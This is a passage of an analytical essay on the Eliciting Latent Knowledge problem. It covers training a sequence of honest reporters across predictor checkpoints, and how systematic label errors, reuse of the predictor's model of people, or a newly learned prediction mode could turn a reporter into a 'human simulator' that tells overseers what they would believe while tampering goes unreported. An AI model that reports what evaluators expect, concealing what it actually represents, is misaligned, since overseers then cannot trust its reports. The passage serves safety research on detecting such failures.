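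An honest answer to one question can then help with others. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest training a general reporter to agree with a trusted reporter that answers only a single question. Suppose the trusted reporter answers that the diamond is gone while the video still shows it. If a later reporter answers that the camera shows what is really in the room, the two answers conflict, and training could penalise the later reporter even though no person had noticed any tampering. This works only for questions whose answers are connected in ways people understand.

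### Mistakes in the labels

A reporter that starts out honest may still become dishonest because of mistakes in the labels. A human simulator can reproduce any mistake that follows from how people think, such as always misreading a certain kind of shadow. It can't predict random mistakes, so these penalise it about as much as an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues therefore worry about systematic errors. They note that some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, regard these as the main obstacle. Yudkowsky expected that the best possible model of the labels would always include the person who gave them.

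Suppose that at one step the penalty is 10 units for the honest update and 60 for switching to the simulator. If each error adds one unit, $E$ systematic errors in a million labels raise the honest reporter's total to $10 + E$, while the simulator's stays at 60. The reporter stays honest only if $E$ is less than 50, which means that fewer than 5 labels in 100,000 are wrong in a predictable way.

The developers can change this limit through $\lambda$, the weight on the complexity penalty. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels with systematic errors, and let each wrong answer add the same amount to the loss. The honest update beats the switch if $\varepsilon + \lambda u_k < \lambda s_k$, where $u_k$ is the update cost and $s_k$ the switching cost. A larger $\lambda$ therefore tolerates more errors. But it also makes training more likely to leave the old reporter as it is. Let $m$ be the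 share of labelled questions that the old reporter would newly get wrong if the developers attached it to the next predictor unchanged. Training updates it only if $\lambda u_k < m$. Together these conditions give

$\frac{\varepsilon}{s_k - u_k} < \lambda < \frac{m}{u_k}$.

A penalty of one unit per error with a million labels corresponds to $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. If $\lambda$ were raised to $10^{-5}$, training would still select the honest reporter with up to 5 errors in 10,000. But the old reporter would then have to get more than 100 questions in a million wrong before training updated it, up from 10. As $s_k$ gets closer to $u_k$, the lower limit on $\lambda$ rises until no value works.

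Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from errors, including penalising only confident mistakes. The developers generate an alternative to each answer and penalise the reporter only if a person judges its answer clearly worse. An honest answer is then penalised only when people are both sure and wrong. This doesn't work well for probabilities, because a person who sees that the diamond stayed put can't say that a forecast of 10% was clearly wrong. A reporter avoids this problem if it answers about one possible outcome at a time, sampled from the predictor.

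Christiano and colleagues would also train AI critics to point out how a person might be mistaken. It doesn't matter if people then refuse to judge many cases, as long as enough confident judgements remain. The researchers don't consider even one error in a billion an extraordinary standard for those judgements. They concede that a sophisticated enough critic might be able to make people doubt anything, and they would rely on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, to prevent this.

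A third suggestion is to look for influential outliers. If a few bad labels can turn an honest reporter into a simulator, those labels will have an unusually large effect on its answers in cases where an honest reporter and a simulator would disagree. Developers can estimate each label's effect from the gradient of the loss, then discard the suspicious labels or have people relabel them more carefully. In a sequence, developers can also compare the labels with the answers of an honest $R_k$, which will differ from the bad labels. Discarding every label that differs from $R_k$'s answers would be unwise, though, because some of them will be correct labels that the reporter needs in order to adapt to the next predictor.

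Using fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues doubt that so few would be enough in the hardest cases, where the honest reporter is very complex. A sequence may have an advantage over a single reporter here, because each stage only has to learn an update. With 10,000 labels and still one unit per error, training would favor the honest update in the example at any error rate below 5 in 1,000.

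These remedies seem promising for mistakes that someone could catch with more time or help. They would not catch an error that the labellers, the critic and the previous reporter all share.

### Predictors that model people

The margin for honesty also shrinks if switching becomes easier, which may happen when a reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people. Stronger predictors will probably model people better. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse that model if developers train it together with the predictor.

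Suppose switching to the human simulator takes 60 units of complexity at every step up to $M_{14}$, then 5 units less with each later predictor, while an honest update always takes 10. Switching takes 15 units at $M_{23}$ and 10 at $M_{24}$, where the two reporters tie. At $M_{25}$ it takes 5, and training selects the human simulator, even though no predictor changed abruptly. ARC's intuition that switching always takes at least some constant amount of complexity may still be correct, but here the constant is too small to prevent the switch.

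Smaller steps would help, since they make each honest update easier without making it any easier to switch. With four steps in place of each one, an update would take 2.5 units, which is less than 5. But reuse makes the strategy much more sensitive to label errors. The margin would be only 2.5 units, so three systematic errors in a million labels would be enough to produce a simulator.

How much easier it becomes for a reporter to switch to predicting what a person would say probably depends on what the predictor is trained to predict. A model that forecasts images of an unattended vault gains little from modeling the vault's owner in detail. A large language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it already computes what a person would be likely to say, and a reporter can repeat this with very little additional computation. Christiano and colleagues worry that as such models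 improve, it will become harder to tell whether their words express what they represent or only predict what a human would say.

Even so, the ELK report does not treat reuse as the central case, although it was Christiano's main example in an earlier post. The main reason is that a self-contained simulator, with its own model of people, can still be simpler than the honest reporter. Christiano and his co-authors add that the self-contained case is easier to explain, requires fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any domain.

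Their main reason is sound when the penalty is on total complexity, but it doesn't apply to a sequence. In the example, switching to a self-contained simulator takes 60 units however complex the honest reporter has become, and the sequence was designed to defeat this kind of simulator. A simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people is more dangerous here, so preventing reuse would be more valuable in a sequence than in the cases Christiano and colleagues had in mind. If developers could keep the switch at 60 units, the honest reporter would survive.

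It isn't clear how they could do that. Some entrants in ARC's contest proposed ways to detect a simulator, for example by training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. ARC's counterexample is a simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could easily adapt it to any other task. ARC argues that if simulation is much simpler than translation, a scrambled simulator could be simpler too. But in a sequence, scrambling makes the switch to a simulator a larger change. If the switch alone takes 5 units and scrambling takes another 20, a detector that only a scrambled simulator could evade would make the honest update, at 10 units, the smaller change. According to ARC, fairly simple scrambling would be enough to defeat the contest entries, so it might take much less than 20.

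A better model of people might also make honest updates easier. To predict what someone standing in the vault will say, a predictor has to connect its representation of the diamond to the word "diamond", and an honest reporter could use that connection. Christiano and colleagues consider whether having people inside the predictor could make ELK easier and are quite sceptical. They expect no overall gain from trying to exploit this, because a human simulator can use the same information. It matters for a sequence whether updating gets easier faster than switching does, and there is no obvious reason to expect that it will.

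### Computation, labels and access to training

If each predictor gets twice the computation of the one before, the whole series takes less than twice the computation of the last predictor. But in a series of thirty, $M_1$ would get only about one part in 500 million of the computation that $M_{30}$ gets, and each doubling might be too large a step for a small update to keep the reporter honest. With steps of only 10%, the series would take much more computation relative to the last predictor, and $M_1$ would still get about a sixteenth as much as $M_{30}$, which may be too much for the first translation to be simple.

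Using checkpoints removes this trade-off because the training run already produces the extra predictors. But an early checkpoint has as many parameters as the final model, so it is simple only in the sense that it has learned little. Predictors that have learned little are also the most likely to model the labelled situations incorrectly and to lack important concepts.

Some developers would have a series of predictors anyway. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that a predictor may need several rounds of training on increasingly sophisticated plans before it can forecast what such plans will do. The predictor from each round could be the next member of the sequence, and its reporter could help people reject bad plans before anyone carried them out to collect data for the next round. A dishonest reporter would then also affect the next predictor's training data.

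Labeling mostly takes human time. At one minute each, a million labels would take about eight person-years of work. If critics and second opinions raised that to ten minutes, the labels would take more than eighty person-years. The developers can use the same labels at every stage, so a longer sequence doesn't multiply the labeling time, but it does add computation for training reporters. If $R_1$ took 10% of the computation used for the final predictor and each of the 29 updates took 1%, the reporters would add 39% in total. That is arguably still within ARC's limit on computation, but a much longer sequence would need updates that use less computation.

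Another objection is that the strategy assumes control over how the predictor is trained, or at least access to checkpoints from earlier in training. The formal statement of ELK allows this, because the developer has the model's architecture, loss function and training algorithm, and can change the training procedure. Saving checkpoints doesn't change how the predictor learns, so it shouldn't make the predictor less capable.

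The objection is stronger for anyone outside the company that trained the model. A regulator or customer who receives only the finished network does not have the series of predictors that the strategy needs. They could try to create one by training smaller models to imitate the network, but these might represent the world quite differently from it, and the last step, to the real predictor, could then be the largest. Developers can use the strategy if they plan for it before training begins, and outsiders can use it only if those developers keep and share the intermediate models.

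## The counterexample of a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting

Developers can usually make each update to an honest reporter smaller by saving more predictors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejected the strategy because one kind of update may stay large no matter how many predictors developers save. A predictor might forecast the world in two fundamentally different ways, which ARC calls modes. When training adds a second mode to the predictor, its forecasts can change very gradually, but an honest reporter needs a translator for the entire new mode at once. If that translator is more complex than a human simulator, training the reporter will add the simulator instead.

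### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

ARC's example of two modes comes from the Game of Life, a simulation that the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Three rules determine the next step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
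- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

A horizontal row of three live cells, with no other live cells nearby, becomes a vertical column after one step and a row again after the next. In the first step, the middle cell survives because it has two live neighbours, and the end cells die because they have only one each. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell come alive because each has three live neighbours. A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

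A model can predict this world by storing which cells are alive and applying the rules, or by tracking objects, such as a glider at a certain place heading in a certain direction. A model that updates every cell makes 400 million updates to forecast a lone glider 400 steps ahead on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. A model that tracks objects moves the glider 100 cells along its diagonal. But it does badly when two gliders collide, because the result depends on exactly how their cells line up.

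Christiano and colleagues use this world in an appendix to the ELK report to make their argument about reporters precise. The people in their version see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. An A has four cells and stays still, a B has three and moves back and forth, and a C flickers between six and eight. A D has five cells and moves diagonally, like a glider, while an E has 13 and moves horizontally or vertically. When objects collide, people call the result "active", a term they use for anything that grows and shrinks at random. They know only roughly what comes next, for instance that something active emits a D on about 2% of steps.

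The predictor in the appendix tracks cells. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observed counts, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D and adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories that have this pattern at that place and time. The human simulator extracts only the counts from each history, works out what a person would infer from them, and averages the results.

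If five cells die in one block just as five unrelated cells come alive in the next, the counts change as they would if a D had crossed the border. The human simulator will probably report a D, but the direct translator won't, because the cells never formed the right pattern.

### Why the honest reporter grows faster

Most parts of these two reporters are simple, so the comparison depends on the direct translator's dictionary, which gives the cell pattern for each object, and the human simulator's set of human rules for how objects behave.

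The dictionary must specify every cell of every pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human rules describe behaviour, and the description "moves diagonally at speed 1" has the same length for an object of five cells as for one of 5,000. Christiano and colleagues assume that the complexity of these rules grows more slowly than the number of cells. If so, the dictionary could be more complex than the rules for large enough objects.

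Some invented numbers illustrate this. The patterns for A to E have 33 cells in total, counting the C at its largest. Say the dictionary takes one unit of complexity per cell, while the human rules start at 200 units and grow in proportion to the square root of the number of cells. The honest reporter is much simpler at first, with 33 units against 200. If every object had 100 times as many cells, the dictionary would take 3,300 units and the human rules only 2,000. The two are equally complex when the objects have about 37 times their original number of cells.

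Penalising computation time has the same problem. The direct translator must compare every cell of a pattern with the grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects become larger, so human inference takes relatively less extra work.

The appendix also assumes that the patterns have no shorter description. A large object made of one small piece repeated many times would need only a short dictionary entry. This doesn't defeat the counterexample, because the breaker can choose objects without such repetition. But it does mean that the size of a mismatch between two models is a poor guide to how complex the translation will be.

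### Adding a second mode to an honest reporter

In the appendix, the predictor models the world in terms of cells, while people think in terms of objects. ARC's account of the contest extends this example to a single predictor that has both models. It doesn't specify which the predictor learns first, but the harder case for people is a predictor that learns the object model first and the cell model later.

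An early predictor might track mostly the same objects as people do. Its reporter would then need little more than a list matching the predictor's objects to people's, so it could easily start out honest. A later predictor might also learn to track cells, because this lets it predict the results of collisions.

ARC suggests that the predictor could run both modes and average their forecasts. If the cell mode has weight $w$, the probability that the predictor gives to an event is

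$p = (1-w)\,p_{\text{objects}} + w\,p_{\text{cells}}.$

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so adding the new mode with weight $w$ changes any forecast by at most $w$. If $w$ is 0.01, no forecast moves by more than one percentage point. The forecasts of successive predictors can therefore be as similar as the developers like.

An honest reporter has to report what both modes represent, so it needs a translator for each. The dictionary of cell patterns is as long when the cell mode has a weight of 0.01 as when it has a weight of 0.9, so the reporter has to add the whole dictionary while the new mode still hardly affects the predictions.

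The numbers in this example are again invented. The reporter already translates the object mode honestly. If it ignores the cell mode, it gives wrong answers to some labelled questions, and these errors add $400w$ units to its loss. It can remove the errors by adding either a human simulator for the cell mode, which takes 60 units of complexity, or a translator, which takes 150.

| Weight of the new mode | Ignore it | Add a human simulator | Add a translator | Selected |
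|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 60 | 150 | Ignore |
| 0.10 | 40 | 60 | 150 | Ignore |
| 0.15 | 60 | 60 | 150 | Tie |
| 0.20 | 80 | 60 | 150 | Simulator |
| 0.50 | 200 | 60 | 150 | Simulator |
| 1.00 | 400 | 60 | 150 | Simulator |

The reporter ignores the new mode until $w$ passes $60/400 = 0.15$, then adds the simulator. The translator is never the best choice. It would become better than ignoring the mode at $w = 0.375$, but by then the simulator has removed the errors. Replacing the simulator with a translator would add 150 units of complexity without improving the fit to the labels.

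Changing the weight of the complexity penalty doesn't help, because it scales the penalty on both additions by the same factor. At one-tenth the weight, the simulator's penalty would be 6 units, still less than the translator's 15, and the simulator would appear sooner, at $w = 0.015$.

A new mode is harmless if translating it is simpler than simulating a person. If the translator took 40 units instead of 150, the reporter would add it once $w$ passed 0.10 and would stay honest. Modes that appear early, while the predictor is still simple, are therefore less concerning than modes that appear late.

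### Why more intermediate predictors do not help

In the earlier example with thirty predictors, one update of 70 units was too large, and an extra predictor could split it into two updates of 35. This worked because the extra predictor's way of representing the world was halfway between its neighbours'. A predictor with half the weight on its cell mode still has a complete cell mode that it uses less, so it isn't halfway between cells and objects in this sense.

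Suppose the developers save a predictor each time $w$ rises by 0.01. At 0.16, the penalty is 64 units for ignoring the mode, 60 for a simulator and 150 for a translator. If they save ten times as many, they reach the same choice at 0.151, where the penalty for ignoring the mode is 60.4 units and the other two are unchanged. The extra predictors only make the simulator appear sooner after 0.15.

Smaller steps could still help if the reporter can build the translator in pieces. Suppose the dictionary entry for gliders takes only 10 of the 150 units but removes half of the errors. The reporter would add this entry at $w = 0.05$. Only $200w$ units of errors would then remain, so the simulator would not be worth adding until $w$ reached 0.30. In a single jump from 0 to 0.28, the reporter would add the simulator instead, because the simulator takes 60 units, while the glider entry and the remaining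 errors total 66.

But this only delays the simulator, since the rest of the dictionary still takes 140 units. To keep the reporter fully honest, the developers would need enough of these useful pieces that take few units to bring the rest of the translator below 60 units before the simulator becomes worth adding. ARC's counterexample makes the substantial assumption that the translator has to be added all at once. It seems that a reporter could learn a dictionary one entry at a time, although this might not be possible for a mode with no separate parts that correspond to human concepts.

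The new mode might also develop gradually out of the old one. ARC argues only that there may be no obvious intermediate between two modes. The Game of Life makes this easy to believe, because it is hard to say what a model halfway between tracking gliders and tracking cells would be.

Some modes might not exist in any saved predictor. Christiano and colleagues discuss a predictor that trains another model while processing an input. For example, it might work out what kinds of objects a scene contains and then train a small special-purpose model to simulate their interactions quickly. This inner model could represent facts that appear nowhere else in the predictor and could differ for every input, so an honest reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem each time. Saving more checkpoints wouldn't introduce the reporter to such a model gradually, because the model exists only while the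 predictor is running. Christiano and colleagues put this case aside until someone solves the simpler one, and they say they have very little idea how hard this case will be.

### A reporter that is honest about only part of the predictor

ARC expects the result to be a mixed reporter, which translates some of what the predictor represents and imitates a person for the rest. Whether it translates or imitates in a given case may depend on how the predictor happens to store the relevant facts.

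In the SmartVault, an older mode might track solid objects in the room, while a newer one tracks the electrical state of the camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the older mode represents the swap, and the reporter reports that the diamond is gone. If a plan corrupts the camera's memory and freezes the picture, perhaps only the newer mode represents the theft that follows. The reporter computes what a person would believe when it handles that mode, so it reports that the diamond is still there.

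The same reporter gives both answers to the same question. People who asked the reporter about many ordinary thefts would find it reliable.

The labelled questions can't reveal the problem. The test in which one person tries to hide a theft from others would expose an ordinary human simulator, but a mixed reporter is harder to catch, because the tricks people can devise are likely to be ones the older mode represents well. Even when a test involves the newer mode, the reporter gives a wrong answer only if a person would.

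Suppose 1% of the tests depend on the newer mode, and the simulator is wrong in 5% of those. The reporter then fails one test in 2,000 on average. If the developers ran 1,000 independent tests, the reporter would have about a 61% chance of passing them all.

The failure rate could be much higher in use than in the tests, because the SmartVault's search favours plans that get past both people and the reporter. The search could select many plans whose tampering only the newer mode represents, even if such plans are very rare in the tests.

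Mixed reporters also make it hard to tell when honesty is lost. As training continues, the predictor may rely more and more on the newer mode, until the older one barely affects its forecasts. The honest part of the reporter remains but has less and less to report. By the time $w$ is close to 1, the reporter is effectively a human simulator, although no single update turned an honest reporter into one. Comparing each reporter's answers with the previous reporter's might show only small changes throughout.

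Developers might do better to check whether the predictor has acquired a new way of predicting and distrust any plan that depends on it. They could do this without translating the new way of predicting.

### Could the predictor contain its own translator?

A predictor with two modes may need to move information between them. In the Game of Life, it could track gliders as objects while they cross empty space and switch to tracking individual cells when gliders are about to collide. It would then need to convert each glider into the corresponding pattern of cells.

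ARC considers this possibility because it could rescue the strategy. A reporter that can already read the object mode could use the predictor's internal translator to read the cell mode. The honest reporter in the appendix needs such a translator, a table that turns objects into cells, so that it can look up the pattern for a D and check whether that pattern appears in the grid. If the predictor already contains this table, the reporter has to learn only where it is and how to search the grid with it. An update that would otherwise take 150 units might take 10 or 20, well below the 60 needed for a simulator.

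ARC answers that training may never produce the internal translator. In the counterexample, direct translation is more complex than either prediction mode. ARC thinks it is then easy to also assume that the predictor gains more by using its limited capacity to improve the new mode than by learning to translate. The new mode would improve until it replaced the old one, and the predictor would never need to connect them.

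The answer is coherent, which is enough under ARC's rules, but the Game of Life does not support it especially well. If a collision affects only a region of 100 by 100 cells, a predictor that uses cells there and objects elsewhere makes 4 million cell updates over 400 steps, compared with 400 million if it uses cells everywhere. A predictor with limited time for each forecast would benefit greatly from being able to switch, so training would strongly favor developing the table of patterns.

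This advantage depends on the two modes being good at different parts of the same forecast. An internal translator is much less useful if each mode handles a different kind of situation, or if the newer mode is both faster and more accurate. The table may also be too long to be worth learning, which becomes more likely as the patterns grow. ARC's counterexample therefore seems most plausible when the modes rarely have to work together, or when the newer mode quickly makes the old one unnecessary.

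Christiano and colleagues give an example that could fit this description, although they use it to illustrate a mismatch between an AI and people. They imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts using unfamiliar principles of sociology, with no reference to what any individual believes or wants. A predictor could use such principles for forecasts about whole societies and a more ordinary model for forecasts about particular people. It might have little need to translate between them, since it would use them for different questions. An honest reporter would still need to work out what the large-scale forecasts imply for individuals.

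### How often this would happen

The counterexample is enough to reject the strategy under ARC's worst-case standard. It describes a coherent case in which training produces a dishonest reporter even though the first reporter is honest, the predictors change as smoothly as desired, and the labels contain no errors. Better labels or more checkpoints would therefore not guarantee an honest reporter.

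ARC does not estimate how often this would happen. Predictors with two modes are probably common. Christiano and colleagues expect that a realistic predictor may use different kinds of models for different situations, and researchers have found networks that use several algorithms for a single task. But a second mode defeats the strategy only if its translator is more complex than a human simulator when the mode becomes important, the reporter can't build enough of the translator in useful pieces, and the predictor has no internal translator that the reporter can reuse. Nobody has shown how often these conditions occur together.

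In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when two models that predict the same things must be translatable into each other. Their two models agree about a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each model's hidden variable must account for the entire connection between the observations, so that once its value is known, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$. They ask when the first model's variable, $\Lambda$, must be a function of the second model's, whatever the second model is.

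Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds exactly when either observation alone is also enough to determine $\Lambda$. They call such a variable a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide no further information about another.

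If $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda$, then $\Lambda$ is part of the information they share. The second model's hidden variable must carry all of that information, so it determines $\Lambda$. The converse holds because the second model can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its hidden variable, and $\Lambda$ is a function of that variable in both cases only if it is a function of each observation.

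This is encouraging for a concept such as a glider, which leaves similar traces in many places as it moves. A cell model that explains why those traces occur together must contain the information that a glider was there. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express.

But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, which is consistent with ARC's counterexample. The cell patterns in the Game of Life can be translated into objects, but the translation takes 150 units to write down, and the theorem puts no limit on a translation's length. Also, the theorem applies to observations on which the two models agree, whereas a predictor gains most from a new mode where that mode predicts something different.

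Rare events pose a further difficulty, because the approximate version of the theorem measures error by the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after one observation. If each of two cameras wrongly shows the diamond as present or absent in only one case in a million, this uncertainty is at most about 0.00002 bits, and the diamond's presence is very nearly a natural latent. A translation could meet the approximate guarantee and still be wrong in that one case, which may be the theft that the owner most wants to know about.

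Wentworth and Lorell also give a more practical reason for optimism. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have largely identified the things a word might refer to. If a predictor's new mode similarly contained something close to the human concept of a diamond, a reporter would need very little extra complexity to find it. Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge by default, both between people and between people and today's neural networks.

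If they are right, most new modes will have short translators, and a sequence of reporters could stay honest through many of them. But a single late mode whose concepts are unlike human ones is still enough to produce a mixed reporter.

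## Modified versions of the strategy

The original strategy trains every reporter on human labels. One reader of the contest results suggested using these labels only at the start and training every later step on the predictors.

### Translating each predictor into the one before it

The developers would proceed as follows.

1. They train the predictors $M_1, \dots, M_N$ as before.
2. For each neighbouring pair, they train a map $g_k$ that takes in the activations of $M_{k+1}$ and outputs the activations that $M_k$ computes on the same input.
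3. They train a reporter $R_1$ for $M_1$ on human labels, with an ordinary complexity penalty.
4. To question $M_N$, they run it, apply the maps one after another, and pass the result to $R_1$.

If $x$ stands for the activations of $M_N$, the answer is $R_1(g_1(g_2(\cdots g_{N-1}(x))))$.

In the original strategy, a reporter may happen to learn a conversion like $g_k$ because doing so keeps the update small. Here the developers train the conversion directly, and they have much more data for it. Each activation of $M_k$ is a value for the conversion to predict, and the developers can get the correct value by running $M_k$. If $M_k$ computes a million activations per video, a thousand videos provide a billion training targets without human work or error.

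A map could still learn to simulate instead of translating, by extracting the observations from $M_{k+1}$ and rerunning $M_k$ on them. The reader thought this less worrying than a human simulator, because $M_k$ is only slightly less complex than $M_{k+1}$. The reader conceded that the gap might not stay small, because extra capacity could make almost no difference for several steps and then suddenly become useful. At that step, simulating $M_k$ might be simpler than translating into it.

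Even when the gap between $M_k$ and $M_{k+1}$ is small, the solution the map learns depends on whether rerunning $M_k$ is simpler than translating $M_{k+1}$ into it. In ARC's counterexample, translation is more complex than either mode of prediction, so rerunning the old mode is simpler. While the predictor averages the two modes, it still computes the old one in full, so the map can match every target without rerunning anything, by copying the old mode's activations and ignoring the new mode. A reporter that ignores the new mode gets some labelled questions wrong, but the map has no errors to correct, so training doesn't push it to pass on what only the new mode represents.

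The same thing can happen without a second mode. In the theft where memory corruption freezes the camera's picture, $M_{11}$ represents the diamond as present and $M_{12}$ represents it as gone. The target for $g_{11}$ is whatever $M_{11}$ computes, so an error-free $g_{11}$ has to discard the fact that the diamond is gone, which the owner needs to know. If every map matched its targets on every input, the chain would reproduce the activations of $M_1$, and $R_1$ would answer as if the developers had never trained the other predictors.

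So the chain can report a fact that $M_1$ misses only if the maps' outputs differ from their targets in the right way. The developers want $g_{11}$ to output the activations that $M_{11}$ would have if it represented the diamond as being in the same place as $M_{12}$ does. They might get this by training the maps only on inputs where neighbouring predictors agree, much as people label only the situations they understand. $M_{11}$ then plays the role of the human labeller and, as with an ordinary reporter, training could produce either a map that translates $M_{12}$'s activations or one that simulates $M_{11}$.

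It is also hard to tell where two predictors agree. Both $M_{11}$ and $M_{12}$ forecast a picture of the diamond in the frozen-camera case, so comparing their forecasts would leave this case in the training set. A better filter would be to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that subtle tampering rarely occurs.

Even maps that generalise as hoped can only express facts using concepts that $M_1$ represents. If $M_1$ represents where the diamond is, the chain might be able to report a theft that $M_1$ could never have detected. If $M_1$ does not distinguish the room from the picture, none of its possible activations correspond to a missing diamond that still appears on camera, so the last map loses that fact. In an intermediate case, $M_1$ represents the diamond and the picture separately, but the two always matched in its training data. $R_1$ would then receive a combination of activations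 that never occurred in its own training, and its answer would be unpredictable.

In the original sequence, each reporter reads its own predictor directly and can learn new concepts from the labels at each stage. Translating between predictors loses both advantages but keeps human error out of the later steps. This might be a reasonable trade for one plain question, such as where the diamond is, if the developers choose an $M_1$ that already represents the answer well.

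### Better evaluators instead of better predictors

The contest entries that relied on increasingly careful overseers changed the labels instead. Let $H(n)$ be the judgement of the $n$th evaluator in a series. $H(1)$ might come from someone who watches the video once, $H(2)$ from the same person given a day to investigate, and later judgements from teams that can run experiments. Suppose the judgements are correct for large enough $n$. The developers train a model on $H(1), \dots, H(N)$, where $H(N)$ comes from the best evaluator available, and hope that it extrapolates to $H(K)$ for some enormous $K$.

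ARC's counterexample is a model that learns to imitate one fixed evaluator $H(M)$, with $M$ greater than $N$. For illustration, suppose each evaluator misses half as many tricks as the one before, so that $H(n)$ misses a share $2^{-n}$ of them. With ten evaluators, the best labels miss about one trick in 1,000. A model that imitates $H(20)$ would miss about one in a million, but the SmartVault's search would look for plans that get past it. If imitating $H(20)$ is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training favours translation.

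The developers could try to fix this by labelling each judgement with its index $n$ and arranging the data so that a model must copy the mistakes of $H(3)$ whenever the index is 3. No single evaluator would fit all the data, because $H(20)$ doesn't make those mistakes. The model would have to learn how judgements depend on $n$, and the developers could then ask it for the judgement at a very large $n$.

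ARC thinks the simplest way to fit such data is probably to model the process that produced it, given the index. Nobody collected judgements with the index 1,000, so if the developers enter that number, the model may treat it as an accident, such as a typo for 10, and output what $H(10)$ would have said. Training can't correct this without judgements from a thousandth evaluator.

The proposals also need a supply of better and better evaluators. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to produce them during training, called iterated amplification. A human expert $H$ splits a hard question into subquestions, several copies of the current model $X$ answer them, and $H$ combines the results. $X$ then learns to predict the team's answers. At first $X$ answers at random, so the team is no better than $H$ alone. Once $X$ has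 learned to answer simple questions, $H$ can use it to help answer slightly harder ones, and the team's answers become a slightly better target for $X$. The team has to stay slightly better than the model throughout training.

The researchers tested this on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model received a permutation of 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 applications. An expert can split a question about 64 applications in half by asking where 32 applications take the item and then where another 32 take it from there. The model learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

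In these experiments, a hand-written algorithm played the part of the human expert. The results show that training towards a target that keeps changing can be stable, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real-world questions.

Like a sequence of reporters, iterated amplification has each model inherit something from an earlier one and is meant to instil the intended behaviour while the model is still weak. But a sequence of reporters passes on a way of reading a predictor's activations and can keep the same labels throughout, whereas iterated amplification passes on a better source of labels and doesn't use a predictor's activations. If a predictor has learned something from billions of videos that no team of people and assistants could work out, amplification gives the team no way to learn it.

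Amplification doesn't remove the human simulator, because the simulator ARC has in mind already imitates the limit of a process in which AI systems help people train further AI systems. ARC allows that such a simulator might be too slow or complex to be selected in training, or might be right about everything, but says that showing either would take a new argument. A more realistic use of amplification in a sequence is to reduce systematic mistakes in the labels. Late in the sequence, better labels may expose a reporter that simulates an unaided person, but a reporter that simulates the amplified team would still fit them.

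### Several reporters at each stage

Developers could also train several reporters for each predictor and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering, much like the stopgap that Christiano and colleagues favour. ARC rejects the idea of instead selecting reporters that agree with each other, because human simulators all imitate the same sort of person and so will agree, outvoting an honest reporter if training favours them. But ARC thinks that a single honest reporter in the group would provide most of the value.

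Suppose each of 20 reporters has an independent 10% chance of translating honestly in a given case of tampering. The chance that at least one of them reports the tampering is then about 88%, while a majority vote would almost always miss it. Rejecting a plan on a single report also causes more false alarms. If each reporter wrongly rejects 1% of good plans, again independently, the group rejects about 18% of them. An owner with plenty of plans to choose from could accept that.

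The weak point in using a group of reporters is the assumption that they are independent. In the counterexample with two modes, a simulator for the new mode is simpler than a translator whatever the random seed, so twenty reporters trained with different seeds will probably all add the simulator. The reporters need to be trained in a way that makes them differ from each other.

One suggestion in the contest was to show each reporter a different random subset of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. ARC replies that if a simulator needs far fewer activations than a translator, almost every subset that allows translation may also allow simulation.

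A sequence offers another source of variety, because the route can affect which reporter results. In the Game of Life example, small steps led a reporter to translate gliders, while one large jump led it to add a simulator. Developers could run several sequences with different checkpoints, penalties or sets of questions. They would probably get mixed reporters, though the mixtures might differ. If one reporter translates the object mode and imitates people for the cell mode, and another does the reverse, together they report any tampering that either mode represents. The group fails where all the reporters imitate people about the same thing. This is most likely for a mode with a very long translator, since every route then favours the simulator.

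Running many sequences also takes a lot of computation. If one sequence of thirty reporters adds 39% to the computation for the final predictor, ten separate sequences add 390%. Sharing the first fifteen reporters and then splitting into ten branches would reduce this to 174%, but one dishonest reporter among the first fifteen would probably spoil every branch.

### Detecting an unfamiliar reason for a prediction

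All of these modifications still require getting the right answer out of the predictor. Developers could pursue a less ambitious goal and check only whether the predictor expects to see the diamond for the usual reason. Christiano proposed this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), an informal account of ARC's research at the time.

The developers first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything. They then look for a mechanistic explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, of why it forecasts such a specific pattern of pixels. For example, the pattern might be stable because the predictor simulates light bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of the diamond, they test whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast. If a thief swaps the diamond for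 a fake between two frames, the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation fails even though the picture is identical.

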